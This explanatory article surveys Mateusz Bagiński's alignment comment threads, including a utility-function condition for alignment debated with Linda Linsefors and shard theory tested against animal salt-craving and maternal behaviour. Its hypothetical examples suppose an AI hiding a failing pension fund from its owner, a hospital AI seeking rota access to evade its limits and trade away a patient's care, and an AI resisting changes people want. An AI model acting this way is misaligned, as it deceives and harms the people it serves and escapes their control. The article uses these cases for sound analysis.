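# Mateusz Bagiński's comment-thread debates on AI alignment concepts

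## Who is Mateusz Bagiński, and what does his comment record contain?

Mateusz Bagiński is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make an AI's goals or conduct serve what the people it affects want. He created the AFFINE seminar, a month-long course on alignment, and writes on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some of his discussion of basic questions is in comments on other people's posts. The three main exchanges are with other alignment researchers: Linda Linsefors on what alignment means, Alex Turner on where values come from, and Steven Byrnes on whether AI can become more useful for safety research without becoming dangerous just as fast.

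Here, an AI is aligned when its goals or conduct serve what the people it affects want. This leaves open questions such as whose wants count when they conflict, and whether good conduct is enough if the goals behind it are bad. The hardest case is superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to check its reasoning or stop it.

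Researchers often represent what an agent wants as a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water might give them 3, 2 and 1. Researchers can then ask, for instance, whether raising an AI's score would lower a person's. QURI, a research group that encodes utility functions in software for decision-making, reports that people frequently confuse the term's very different uses. A utility function can describe what somebody wants, or it can be code that a program uses to choose among options, and the code won't necessarily match what the person wants.

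### Posts and the AFFINE seminar

Bagiński wrote *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, using ideas from a colleague, Justin. The paper is about Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide to the thing it stands for once someone starts optimising the measure. An AI trained to maximise a score that only partly captures its makers' wishes can fail in this way.

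The post models the problem as a causal chain. An agent controls an intervention, the intervention affects a target the agent cares about, and the target affects a measurement the agent can read. The agent starts from a utility function over the target and works backwards, valuing each intervention by the expected utility of the target if it makes that intervention. It then picks the intervention with the highest value.

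An agent can be wrong about cause and effect in three ways. It may have the causal structure wrong. For example, drug developers targeted the amyloid plaques associated with Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom. It may also know what causes what but misjudge the shape of the relationship, as doctors did when they advised keeping small children away from allergens, which kept the children's immune systems from learning which foods are safe. Finally, it may misjudge randomness. A planner who underestimates how often extreme accidents happen will prepare badly for the worst of them. Any of these errors may arise during learning, from a later change in the world, or from the agent's own intervention.

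Failures caused by the agent's own intervention seem especially relevant to a powerful AI, which would change its surroundings a great deal. But Mateusz grants that, strictly, no intervention can break a correct causal diagram. If one seems to, the diagram left out a variable, and knowing that the failure belongs in this category isn't enough to identify which one.

The post also claims that all Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding causal relationships. A Goodhart failure occurs when the result disappoints and the agent then sees that it should have intervened differently, so whether the claim is true depends on what "should have" means. The claim is close to true by definition if the phrase refers to what the agent could have worked out beforehand, but false if it refers to hindsight, since a sensible gamble can lose without the gambler having been wrong about anything.

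In a 2025 post, Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, who publishes as Ishual, argue that people who join leading AI companies to make AI safer should state their views publicly if they think the race between those companies is unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They argue that those with influence inside a company should also press it to let employees speak without retaliation, and publicly announce any refusal.

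Bagiński and Buteau argue that silence hinders common knowledge, in which people know a thing and also know that others know it. They also argue that silence almost guarantees that working inside a company will partly corrupt the person who stays quiet, and that it provides cover for people who join for other motives. The point about common knowledge is the most solid, because outsiders can hardly take account of a belief that nobody voices. The claim about corruption is much harder to check. Bagiński and Buteau themselves say that people are equally exposed to the company's influence whether or not they speak out, so speaking out would have to protect them from that influence, which is a psychological claim that needs evidence.

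The argument is also conditional, since it concerns what honesty requires of people who already prefer a ban to the present course. A researcher who thinks a ban undesirable can accept the whole argument and have nothing to announce. The difficult case is a researcher who would welcome a ban but thinks it politically out of reach, because dissenting publicly would certainly reduce their influence at work, for an uncertain benefit outside it. Even so, this post is the clearest evidence of Bagiński's own position. It says that a saner world would coordinate not to build existentially dangerous AI until people know how to do so safely.

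His largest project is AFFINE, whose first seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at Hostačov, near Prague. In its call for applications, AFFINE complained that the AI safety field neglects aligning superintelligence and spends its resources on monitoring, steering and measuring much weaker systems. The organisers therefore asked participants to spend the month learning, teaching one another and debating, and told them not to aim at new research. The thirty participants had talks, workshops and an app where each could offer to explain a topic. According to AFFINE's account of the month, most of the expertise passed between participants rather than from mentors.

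The reasoning behind the format is relevant to the debates with Linsefors and Byrnes. AFFINE's organisers think researchers cannot yet state the central problems of alignment satisfactorily, so a programme that demands quick results will push newcomers towards smaller problems that are already clearly formulated. They expect AI to be a poor substitute for people in formulating such problems. AI systems are getting very good at well-specified problems with a clear test of success, they write, but finding the right question has no such test, and people struggle to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves. This is the organisers' collective account, and Bagiński may not agree with all of it.

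Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6. These are good scores, but they come from people who had chosen to spend a month at the event, and there was no comparison group. The organisers concede that they cannot measure whether they achieved their main aim, freeing participants from the pressure to produce.

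In a later funding application, AFFINE named Bagiński, Julia Persson and Noa "Ouro" Hölzer as its core team and announced a second seminar for January 2027. The team also hopes to start a longer fellowship.

The call for applications listed Linsefors and Byrnes, who both appear in Bagiński's comment threads, as mentors. It also listed Abram Demski, the researcher whose argument Bagiński and Byrnes discuss. AFFINE's later list of mentors includes Bagiński, Demski and Linsefors but not Byrnes. The threads all predate the seminar. Most of the people in them believe that superintelligence is dangerous but disagree about how to think about it.

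### The comment record

LessWrong is a public site for essays and discussion on reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical work on alignment. Only members can post there directly, and its contents also appear on LessWrong. On both sites, readers can reply to a post or to one another's comments, so a thread may branch into several conversations. Each user has a page listing their comments, newest first, with some of the replies.

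The Alignment Forum page *All of Mateusz Bagiński's Comments + Replies* held eight comments in September 2025. Three are from the exchange with Byrnes about whether more reliable AI would give safety researchers extra time. Three more are to Linsefors, about whether two utility functions can define alignment, and one is to Turner, about animal behaviour that seems hard to explain by learning from reward. The page shows no reply to the eighth.

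In that unanswered comment, Bagiński proposes "standardized communication protocols", apparently as a feature that many complex systems share. The page does not give the title of the post above it. He offers language as the obvious example, followed by bodies, where a single hormone or neurotransmitter often has similar effects in many places. His other example is software, where programs exchange messages in a fixed format, so the answer to a request has a roughly predictable form, and a request that fails should fail in a predictable way.

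If ten parts of a system must all communicate and each pair uses a private code, the system needs 45 codes. With a shared format it needs only one, and engineers (or evolution) can change the inside of one part without disturbing the other nine, as long as its messages stay the same. If such formats appear in both designed and evolved systems, that would suggest that complex systems in general are under pressure to develop them, and that they aren't merely a habit of engineers.

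The hormone example is weaker than the software one, however. Adrenaline is a standard signal, but it narrows some blood vessels and widens others, depending on the receptors in the tissue. A software protocol usually fixes both the format of a message and the kind of response it should get. Common descent could also explain the biological cases. Evolution reuses existing molecules, so a hormone may be widespread whether or not standardisation brings any benefit. The comment is best read as a suggestion, and nobody took it up.

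LessWrong's version of *All of Mateusz Bagiński's Comments + Replies* is longer and far more varied, with comments on AI alongside remarks on grammar, psychiatric diagnosis and the naming of scientific laws. A copy from spring 2025 covers only a short period, ending around May of that year. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, Bagiński had nine comments by May 2026, including practical notes about applying to AFFINE. The two lists that contain the alignment debates both end before the first seminar, so they cannot show whether it changed his mind about anything.

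One technical comment on the Effective Altruism Forum responds to a comparison between evolution and gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small adjustments. The other writer had said that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction. Bagiński replied "Dropout?", referring to a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. The parallel is reasonable but partial. Genes under recombination and units under dropout must both work in changing combinations, but dropout does not combine two successful networks into a third. In the same comment, Bagiński corrected a statement about the germline, the line of cells that passes to offspring, noting that only non-sponge animals keep it strictly separate from the rest of the body.

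### How he argues

These comments are typically brief, though the one-word reply is an extreme case. Bagiński often asks for a sharper definition. When Linsefors offered an operationalisation of alignment, meaning a restatement precise enough to test or build on, he asked her what would make such a restatement helpful. He also likes to raise test cases. Shard theory is the hypothesis that values are many context-dependent influences on decisions, built up by learning from reward. Bagiński asked Turner how it could account for mammals that avoid the young of their own species until pregnancy changes their behaviour.

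At other times he restates someone else's argument. In the thread with Byrnes, he set out Demski's argument step by step, and later explained that he had mostly been speaking from his model of it, or perhaps his steelman (the strongest version of an argument, stated by someone who need not hold it). Those steps are therefore not evidence of what Bagiński believes.

The same caution applies to a comment about superintelligence and democracy on Bagiński's LessWrong list. He offered to "steelman a devil's advocate" and imagined an ASI that wants to give people what they want, finds that existing political systems combine their preferences badly, and moves the world to a better method. People would then have more influence over their societies, and in that sense the result would be more democratic. The argument holds for influence over outcomes but is weaker on consent, since an AI that replaces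 a constitution without asking has already overridden the people it means to empower. The user sanyer objected that the worry had been about an ASI aligned only with whoever controls it, which sanyer thought much more likely than one aligned with a whole country or with humanity. The steelman doesn't apply to that case, because it assumes an ASI that wants to give people in general what they want.

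His restatements can also be wrong, but he tends to phrase them as questions, which makes them easy to correct. Bagiński asked Vladimir Nesov, a frequent LessWrong commenter, whether he meant that any newly scalable process would "foom", or grow explosively, until the returns fell too low. Nesov said not necessarily. He was claiming only that abundance brings a process to maturity at some point, and that people don't foresee this while the thing is still scarce and handmade.

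Bagiński does take positions of his own in comments. In spring 2025 he argued that China's government could want useful AI, and want to keep up with the West, without believing Western claims about AGI or superintelligence. As evidence he cited a machine translation of an essay by China's science minister, Yin Hejun, in which he found plans to improve particular activities with AI but no mention of an AI that could do everything. Another user, eggsyntax, warned that machine translation may lose context that matters in official Chinese texts. The warning doesn't affect the logical point that a state can invest heavily in AI without expecting superintelligence. It does make Bagiński's reading of Yin's essay less certain, and he had said himself that he does not speak Chinese.

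## Can alignment be defined by how two utility functions move together?

The exchange between Bagiński and Linsefors is the earliest of the three main threads. Linsefors, a physicist and AI safety researcher, had offered two operationalisations of alignment. Bagiński's comment list does not quote either, but she describes both in her replies.

Bagiński began with her second attempt, asking what would make such a high-level operationalisation helpful or, in her terms, whether she could operationalise the helpfulness of an operationalisation.

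Linsefors thought this a good question and said she had no good model for answering it. Her short answer, that a good operationalisation is one that helps to achieve alignment, is close to circular. She also offered two rough criteria. She favoured mathematical descriptions because they are more precise, and descriptions of an AI's internal properties because they are more useful to a designer than descriptions of outcomes, as long as they are correct. Her first attempt did well on both criteria but didn't point to what people want. The second stated the outcome people want but included nothing that would help achieve it.

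Bridge-building has the same difficulty. "It must not collapse" is the right aim but doesn't specify which beams to use, and a precise beam specification is useless if the finished bridge can't carry the traffic.

### The proposal

Bagiński then asked whether Linsefors could restate her second attempt as a relationship between two utility functions, in which increasing one, with background conditions held constant, is guaranteed not to decrease the other. In calculus terms, he wrote, their respective derivatives would be non-negative under every background condition. If U_A is a person's utility function and U_B is an AI's, they may rise together, or one may change while the other stays constant, but they may never move in opposite directions.

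Linsefors liked this condition for two reasons. People don't want an AI to gain utility for itself while making things worse for them, and they don't want it to resist when they try to improve things for themselves. Each reason covers one direction of the condition, the second because an AI whose utility falls whenever a person's rises has a motive to resist.

She asked what the inequalities imply about the two functions, and whether he could find an example of non-identical functions that satisfy the condition. Bagiński had no specific example, so he sketched how the two might be connected. In his sketch, both utility functions ultimately depend on the state of the world, each through latent variables in its agent's world model, which are quantities the agent infers from its observations. A utility therefore changes only when new observations change the agent's picture of the world. He assumed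 that both agents perceive the world quite accurately.

That assumption matters because if a person's utility responds to their picture of the world, an AI can raise it by improving the world or by making the picture look better. A system that hides a failing pension fund from its owner keeps the owner's utility high until the money runs out. Accurate perception rules this out, but people could not count on perceiving accurately around a superintelligence that controlled much of what they saw. The condition would need U_A to depend on the world itself, and then nobody could verify it just by asking people how satisfied they are.

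### The counterexample

Linsefors, in *All of Linda Linsefors's Comments + Replies*, answered with an example in which almost every pair of functions fails the condition. Suppose the person's utility is U_A = 3x + y, where x and y are two things they care about. She thought the condition would hold only if the AI's utility were U_B = f(3x + y), where the slope f′ is never negative. This means the AI's utility can depend on x and y only through the person's total utility, and can never fall as that total rises.

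Suppose x is the number of nursing hours a hospital provides and y the number of cleaning hours. A patient with this utility function values an hour of nursing three times as much as an hour of cleaning, so is indifferent to swapping one nursing hour for three cleaning hours. If the AI gained from that swap, it would still gain from a swap for slightly fewer than three cleaning hours, which would leave the patient worse off. If the AI lost from the swap, it would gain from the reverse, and would still gain from giving up slightly more than three cleaning hours for one nursing hour, which would also leave the patient worse off. The AI avoids both problems only if it is indifferent wherever the patient is.

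An AI with the utility function U_B = x + y values an hour of nursing and an hour of cleaning equally. The hospital starts with 100 hours of each, and the AI replaces one hour of nursing with two of cleaning. Its own utility rises from 200 to 201, while the patient's falls from 400 to 399. If the patient asked for the opposite change, one more hour of nursing and two fewer of cleaning, the patient would gain 1 and the AI would lose 1, so the AI would have a reason to resist. Both of the things Linsefors wanted to prevent have happened, although the patient and the AI both value nursing and cleaning.

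The AI and the patient disagree only about how many cleaning hours a nursing hour is worth. Any swap at between one and three cleaning hours per nursing hour helps the AI and hurts the patient. Bringing the AI's values closer to the patient's narrows this range but doesn't close it. With U_B = 2.9x + y, swaps at rates between 2.9 and 3 are still harmful. An AI able to trade at 2.95 could replace all 100 nursing hours with 295 cleaning hours, gaining 5 while the patient lost 5. That loss is small on the patient's own scale because the added cleaning nearly makes up for losing all the nursing. But the loss would grow with the size of the trade, and a powerful AI could make very large trades.

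The result also holds with more than two goods and with utilities that aren't straight-line. At any point, a smooth utility function has a gradient, a list of the rates at which utility changes as each variable rises. Here the patient's gradient is (3, 1) and the AI's is (1, 1). For a small change, the change in utility is the sum of each rate times the change in its variable.

Let a be the patient's gradient and b the AI's, both scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. A small step in the direction b − a changes the AI's utility in proportion to 1 − cos θ and the patient's in proportion to cos θ − 1. So whenever the gradients point in different directions, this step raises the AI's utility and lowers the patient's. To rule out such steps when there are a thousand variables, the AI would have to match the patient's relative weights on all thousand at every point, except where one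 of the two is indifferent to every small change.

One reading of Bagiński's proposal survives Linsefors's objection, which requires x and y to change together. Bagiński held background conditions constant, and if cleaning counts as a background condition while nursing varies, then U_B = x + y satisfies his proposal. More nursing is better for both agents at any fixed level of cleaning, and more cleaning is better for both at any fixed level of nursing. But Bagiński's sketch seems to treat the background conditions as the whole state of the world, which gives no principled way to decide what stays fixed. This weaker reading also permits the trade that hurts the patient, so it is a poor definition of alignment.

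### What the condition still allows

The answer to Linsefors's question about functions that aren't identical is therefore yes, but in a limited sense. The AI could have U_B = 2(3x + y) + 5, but this gives the same ranking of outcomes as the patient's function. A constant f also meets the condition, because its slope is zero, but an AI with that function cares about nothing. It neither gains nor loses anything by harming the patient, so the condition removes a motive for harm without adding a motive to help or be careful.

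The condition must be even stricter when outcomes are uncertain. Let u stand for the patient's total, 3x + y, and let the AI's utility be u², which rises with u as long as u is positive. Suppose the choice is between a certain u of 60 and a coin toss between 0 and 100. The patient's expected utility is 60 for the safe option and 50 for the toss, while the AI's is 3,600 for the safe option and 5,000 for the toss. An AI that maximises expected utility will gamble with the patient's welfare against the patient's wishes, even though the two rank all certain outcomes the same way. To prevent this, f has to be a straight line, which makes the AI's utility the same as the patient's on another scale.

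Linsefors added that the problem remains, in theory, even if both agents are satisficers. A satisficer settles for a good enough result instead of pursuing the best one, so it might seem to have little reason to trade away what somebody else values. She suggested replacing x and y with sigmoids of other variables. These S-shaped curves level off at both ends, so each good matters less and less once there is plenty of it.

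The curve flattens but keeps rising, so the gradients shrink without ever lining up. Suppose the curve is the standard sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, and p and q are the underlying amounts of nursing and cleaning, measured from the middle of the curve. Starting from p = q = 0, lowering p by 0.1 and raising q by 0.2 lowers the patient's utility by about 0.025 and raises the AI's by about the same amount. Starting from p = q = 5, where both goods are near their ceiling, the same change lowers the patient's utility by about 0.0009 and raises the AI's by about 0.0005. The AI's incentive to make this change is far weaker there but has the same sign, so "in theory" is a fair qualification.

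By contrast, a satisficer with a hard cutoff has flat utility past the cutoff, so it has nothing more to gain from a harmful trade there. It is also indifferent to harm that leaves it above the cutoff. Before reaching the cutoff, though, it can make the same harmful trades as any other agent.

The thread stops at this counterexample, and neither researcher's list shows a further reply from Bagiński. He may have agreed or moved on. He had posed the condition as a question, and Linsefors's counterexample is a good answer to it. Read strictly, the condition requires little more than that an AI rank outcomes as the person does or else be indifferent. This is more precise than her second attempt, but it also gives a designer no help in producing such an AI.

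Defining alignment this way also leaves out why the two functions match. Linsefors wrote *How I think about alignment* in August 2022 at Refine, which LessWrong's *Refine* page describes as an incubator for conceptual research. In her account, alignment involves a causal link from the values in somebody's head to the AI's actions. The AI should do what it does because people want it to. She noted that influence alone isn't enough, since people's values also shape the behaviour of a deceptive AI, though not in the way they would like.

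The difference shows up when people change their minds. If the patient recovers and starts to care more about cleaning, an AI with a fixed copy of the old function no longer satisfies the condition, while one with the right causal link would notice and adjust. One reader objected in the comments that human values are undefined for most situations a superhuman AI will encounter. If so, there would often be no U_A for U_B to match.

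The AI may not have a utility function either. In another comment, Linsefors observed that any policy can count as goal-directed if one assumes a contrived enough utility function, which is true but unhelpful. She also expected that a trained AI would be a collection of heuristics and partial goals, "not very coherent, just like humans". Engineers could hardly check the gradient of a function that such a system doesn't contain. They could fit one to its past behaviour, but it may not predict what the system does with new options.

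### Limiting what the AI can do

Neither researcher discussed an obvious repair, which is to require the condition only for changes the AI can make. The step b − a is harmless if the AI cannot move the world in that direction.

Suppose the hospital AI controls only a fund of new donations, so it can add nursing or cleaning hours but can't remove either. Every change available to it now raises both utilities, so U_B = x + y passes, as does any other function that increases with both x and y. The designers no longer need to know the patient's three-to-one ratio, only which things the patient wants more of, which is far easier to find out.

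Even under the restricted condition, the AI may not choose what is best for people. If a donation buys either one hour of nursing or two of cleaning, the AI will choose cleaning, which gives it 2 units of utility instead of 1. The patient gains 2 but would have gained 3 from nursing. The condition only protects people from becoming worse off than they already are, which may be acceptable for a narrow system.

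The repair becomes much less convincing as the AI grows more capable. Suppose it learns to edit the staff rota and can now turn 100 nursing hours into 200 cleaning hours, which raises its own utility by 100 and lowers the patient's by 100. Its utility function hasn't changed, and the designers' check was correct for the actions they had listed. But such a check doesn't cover actions nobody thought of, and a superintelligence would presumably find many.

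The AI also has a motive to look for them. Access to the rota is worth up to 100 units of utility to it because its values differ from the patient's. An AI with U_B = 3x + y might also want access, but only to make changes that the patient would welcome. So the AI has a motive to get around the limits on its actions in exactly the cases where they are needed. Safety then depends on how well people enforce those limits, and the relationship between the utility functions no longer guarantees it.

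Linsefors's *How I think about alignment* points towards limits of a different kind. She describes an aligned AI as an amplifier of human will, and her main example is a servomotor that adds force to a driver's steering. The motor doesn't need a copy of the driver's values because the driver feels what the car is doing and corrects it at once. She didn't know how to extend this to a superintelligence, and wondered whether a long delay between an action and its outcome would make the approach fail. With a delay of years, the patient would discover that the nurses were missing long after the AI had dismissed them.

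In a separate comment, she suspected, with low confidence, that autonomous aligned AIs are impossible to build and that the best option is a hybrid system with humans in the loop. She thought such a system could eventually give people everything they want, but would be much slower and less intelligent than one without the humans. It could compete only if nobody built the unsafe alternative, so she concluded that the world needs AI governance. The hospital example supports part of this, because limiting what an AI can do also limits what it can do for people, and a developer in a race will be tempted to loosen those limits.

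### Many people's preferences

The strict condition no longer works if the AI must also satisfy a second patient, whose utility is x + 3y. U_B would have to depend only on 3x + y to satisfy the first patient and only on x + 3y to satisfy the second. Only a constant function does both, so an AI counts as aligned with both patients only if it cares about neither nursing nor cleaning.

An AI that serves a group therefore needs some way to combine preferences. In Bagiński's 2025 steelman about democracy, a superintelligence was supposed to improve how this is done. He described its new method as "much more nearly-Pareto-over-normative-uncertainty-optimal". Roughly, this means it would be hard to find another method that did better by some plausible moral standards without doing worse by others.

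That compares moral standards, and it doesn't promise that everyone gains. If the AI adds the two patients' utilities, the total is 4x + 4y. Swapping one nursing hour for two cleaning hours then raises it by 4, but the first patient loses 1 and the second gains 5. A rule that allowed only changes harming nobody would protect the first patient, but it would also let anyone who benefits from present arrangements block reform. The superintelligence in the steelman would have to choose between such rules or find a compromise. People could reasonably dispute its choice, even if they agreed that existing institutions aggregate preferences badly.

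The user sanyer had replied that an AI "narrowly aligned" with its creators or controllers was much more likely, because nobody creates technology in a vacuum. In their economics paper *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) similarly distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of an AI's operator, from social alignment, with the goals of the wider society the AI affects.

A narrowly aligned AI can pass Bagiński's condition perfectly if the test compares it only with its controller. If the first patient is the controller and U_B = 3x + y, the AI will give up two cleaning hours for one more nursing hour, which raises the controller's utility by 1 and lowers the other patient's by 5. This system is misaligned under the broader definition of alignment, which includes everyone the AI affects.

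Sanyer's estimate of likelihood is plausible, although Sanyer gives only a brief reason for it. Developers choose what to train and can test a system against their own wishes. To serve everyone, they would have to settle the disputed question of whose preferences count, and the answer may go against their own interests. But laws and customers can push developers to consider outsiders. Controllers are also usually companies or governments, whose members disagree, so even a narrowly aligned AI would need some rule for combining their preferences.

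## Can learning from reward explain what animals value?

The exchange with Linsefors took a person's utility function as given, whereas shard theory is meant to explain where a person's values come from. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), set out the theory in a 2022 post, *The shard theory of human values*. In June 2023 Bagiński replied with two examples from animal behaviour, and Turner largely conceded that they count against the theory.

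### How reward is supposed to build values

On the AI alignment podcast AXRP (2023), Pope described the theory's assumptions about the brain. Genes lay out the brain's regions and fix some simple behaviour, such as the heartbeat and perhaps flinching from pain, but the planning regions learn almost everything after birth. They learn partly by predicting the next sensory input, which machine-learning researchers call self-supervised learning. They also learn by reinforcement, in which the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led up to a reward. Genes specify the circuits that issue rewards, but these circuits respond to simple things such as sugar or a smiling face.

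CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates this with friendship. Someone tells a joke, and a friend's smile triggers a reward. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. After many such episodes, the person has a friendship "shard", which becomes active in similar situations.

Pope and Turner's longer example is a baby who gets a reward from the sugar in juice and so learns to grab any juice pouch in view. Once the baby can keep track of things out of sight, it may happen to turn round, see the pouch and drink. The reward then strengthens turning round when there is juice behind it. Later, when the baby can make plans, the juice shard favours plans that lead to juice, while other shards favour other plans. The shards need not form a single utility function.

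Pope gave AXRP two reasons this matters for AI. If people want an AI to respect their values, it helps to know what those values are. More ambitiously, he thinks the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by the same process people do. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a second painter will also reproduce brushwork and texture that nobody thought to specify. The analogy supports his approach only if the copied process includes everything that shaped the original values. Bagiński's examples suggest that values may depend on more than reward and prediction.

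### The salt experiment

One of Bagiński's examples was a rat that suddenly craves salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained twelve female rats with metal levers that came out of the walls, each with its own sound. One lever always preceded a squirt of 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall preceded sugar solution, and a third preceded nothing. The rats received the solutions without having to press anything. They soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

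After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state these animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. They showed no new interest in the other two levers. The researchers let them taste the salt again only after this test, and the rats then showed signs of pleasure 40 times as often as on any earlier day. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

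Twelve animals is a small sample, but essentially all of them changed in the same way. Robinson and Berridge grant that earlier training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find any lever attractive, but that wouldn't explain why the third lever still didn't attract them.

A simple learning rule shows the difficulty. Suppose a rat's estimate of a cue starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, which is −1 for disgusting salt and +1 for delicious salt. After 50 disgusting squirts, the estimate is about −0.995. It would then take seven delicious squirts in a row to make the estimate positive, but the real rats changed their behaviour before they had received any. Including the rat's bodily state in the estimate doesn't obviously help, since the rat has no experience of that state to learn from.

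Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model in which a cue's appeal is r + log κ, plus a discounted value for what follows later. The value learned from experience is r, and κ depends on the present state of the brain and body. If r is −2 and κ is 1, r + log κ is −2, because log 1 is 0. If κ rises to 20, r + log κ is about +1 and the rat approaches. But if κ raised the appeal of every cue, the third lever should have become attractive too. The boost must be limited to cues that the rat associates with salt, so the brain must have some way to identify them.

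*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), the Byrnes post that Bagiński cited, tries to explain the rats' behaviour. Byrnes rules out any reinforcement learning that discovers what is rewarding only from past rewards. He also rules out a fixed reflex, because the link between the lever and the salt was arbitrary and the rats had to learn it. His favoured explanation combines learning with an innate rule. Signals from the taste buds train part of the brain to recognise which thoughts tend to precede a salty taste. A hardwired circuit then rewards the rat for having such a thought when it is short of salt.

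Byrnes has since marked that post as deprecated, but kept the central idea. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) places the innate rule in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem. The learned prediction, "salt is coming", is the same whether or not the rat needs salt, but the steering subsystem responds to it differently depending on that need.

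The post also describes an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine that seems to show the opposite. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, only those that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more often than they pulled the chain. The rats apparently had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

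Byrnes suggests that timing may explain the difference. The salt arrived in the rat's mouth the moment the lever withdrew, but a thirsty rat had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He thinks predictions about the body fade within seconds, while a learned sense that a plan is good extends much further into the future. He cites Dickinson and Balleine's finding that changes in hunger directly affected flap opening but not lever pressing. If he is right, innate drives in rats act only over short periods, and learning from reward still explains much of what rats do to get food and drink.

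He also allows that past reward might explain the salt result. Ordinary feed is slightly salty, and the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt, so they could have learned that salt tastes better when they need it. This isn't his main guess, and the rats would have had to generalise a long way, from mildly salty feed to a taste that had always disgusted them. Researchers could test this explanation with rats that had never tasted salt in their food before the training began.

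### Mothers and pups

Bagiński's other example was maternal behaviour. In many mammal species, females avoid or even kill young until they become mothers. He wrote that pregnancy hormones rewire the mother's brain, and that she looks after her own young as soon as they are born, though she has never done so before. He asked whether the hormones might change her reward circuit so that simple actions with the pups become highly rewarding, and whether she could learn the more complex behaviour from there.

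His description fits some animals better than others. According to *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (2023), virgin female rats typically ignore pups and wild house mice attack them, but virgin laboratory mice often care for pups spontaneously. The change in behavior also starts before the mother gives birth. On day 18 of pregnancy, female mice retrieved pups in about 40 seconds on average, compared with 478 seconds for virgins. The pregnant mice also retrieved pups, crouched, built nests and groomed in sequence, while virgins mostly sniffed and groomed the pups and went in and out of the nest.

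Rats don't have to be pregnant to become maternal, though. Virgin rats usually avoid pups at first, but *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* (2024), a review, reports that continuous exposure can make virgin females, juveniles and even adult males care for them. This takes from one day in young females to seven in adult males. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which adult virgin females typically took six to eight days, and females without ovaries could also become maternal. The virgins in the 2025 study itself never did, although they lived with pups from the pups' birth until the final test eight or nine days later. The earlier rats may have become maternal because the experimenters gave them new young pups every day.

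Virgin mice learn faster, and their progress looks like learning from reward. In *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, virgins took 402 seconds to retrieve all the pups on the first day, 168 on the second and 73 on the third. Mothers took about 67 seconds on the first day, but they may already have practised on their own litters, so their speed doesn't rule out learning.

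Bagiński's suggestion fits these results fairly well. Shard theory doesn't require the reward circuits to stay the same throughout life, and the virgin mice improved with practice. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* (2022) similarly concludes that exposure may gradually activate the circuitry for maternal care, while hormones, birth and lactation speed this up.

But a reward can strengthen an action only after the animal has performed it. If a rat avoids pups, making licking them rewarding will have no effect until something brings the rat close. Days in a cage with pups can get a virgin rat to approach them, but newborn pups can't wait a week for their mother to get used to them. So the hormones probably also reduce the mother's aversion, or make pups attractive before she has touched one. That would directly change what she wants, and reward would then improve how she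 acts on it.

Evidence also suggests that exposure to pups doesn't produce everything a mother does. In *Wired for motherhood*, virgin mice that had lived with a mother's pups from birth retrieved them as quickly as she did, but exposure did not make virgins aggressive in defence of the pups. The behaviour of male mice is also difficult to explain by learning from reward. According to *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals*, more than 90% kill pups they meet in the first few days after mating, but 80 to 90% of those males care for pups they meet later. A father that has not yet been near a pup has had no chance to learn that caring for one is rewarding.

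The salt case is harder for the theory to explain than the maternal one. A new mother can touch her pups and find it rewarding, so she can learn from the experience. The rats went to the lever before they had tasted any salt in their new state, so they could not yet have learned from a change in how rewarding it was. Bagiński offered his explanation only for the mothers.

### Turner's concession

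In the thread's last comment, Turner replied that he had been wondering about the salt result for a while. He thought "hardcoded" hypotheses predicted both results more strongly than shard theory did. A pure version of the theory, with only reinforcement and self-supervised learning, therefore "loses points", and in his opinion other mechanisms must be involved. He added that he might be missing some of the theory's implications.

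The concession weakens an argument central to the theory. Pope and Turner had reasoned that genes can't attach a preference directly to a learned concept, because the concept may form in a different place in every brain. In Byrnes's explanation of the salt result, the genes only have to provide a fixed signal, such as the taste of salt. The brain can learn from that signal which of its thoughts are relevant, so the genes don't have to specify where the concept forms.

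Pope accepted this explanation on AXRP, less than two weeks after Bagiński's comment. He called the link between the innate circuit and the learned concept a "learned pointer", and said he had never meant that the brain was a blank slate. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that this seemed different from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the brain must remember what an action led to as well as whether it was rewarding. Pope didn't think the difference was large. In his view, the brain can select behaviour that scores highly on a particular measure, such as a salt detector, instead of on reward in general.

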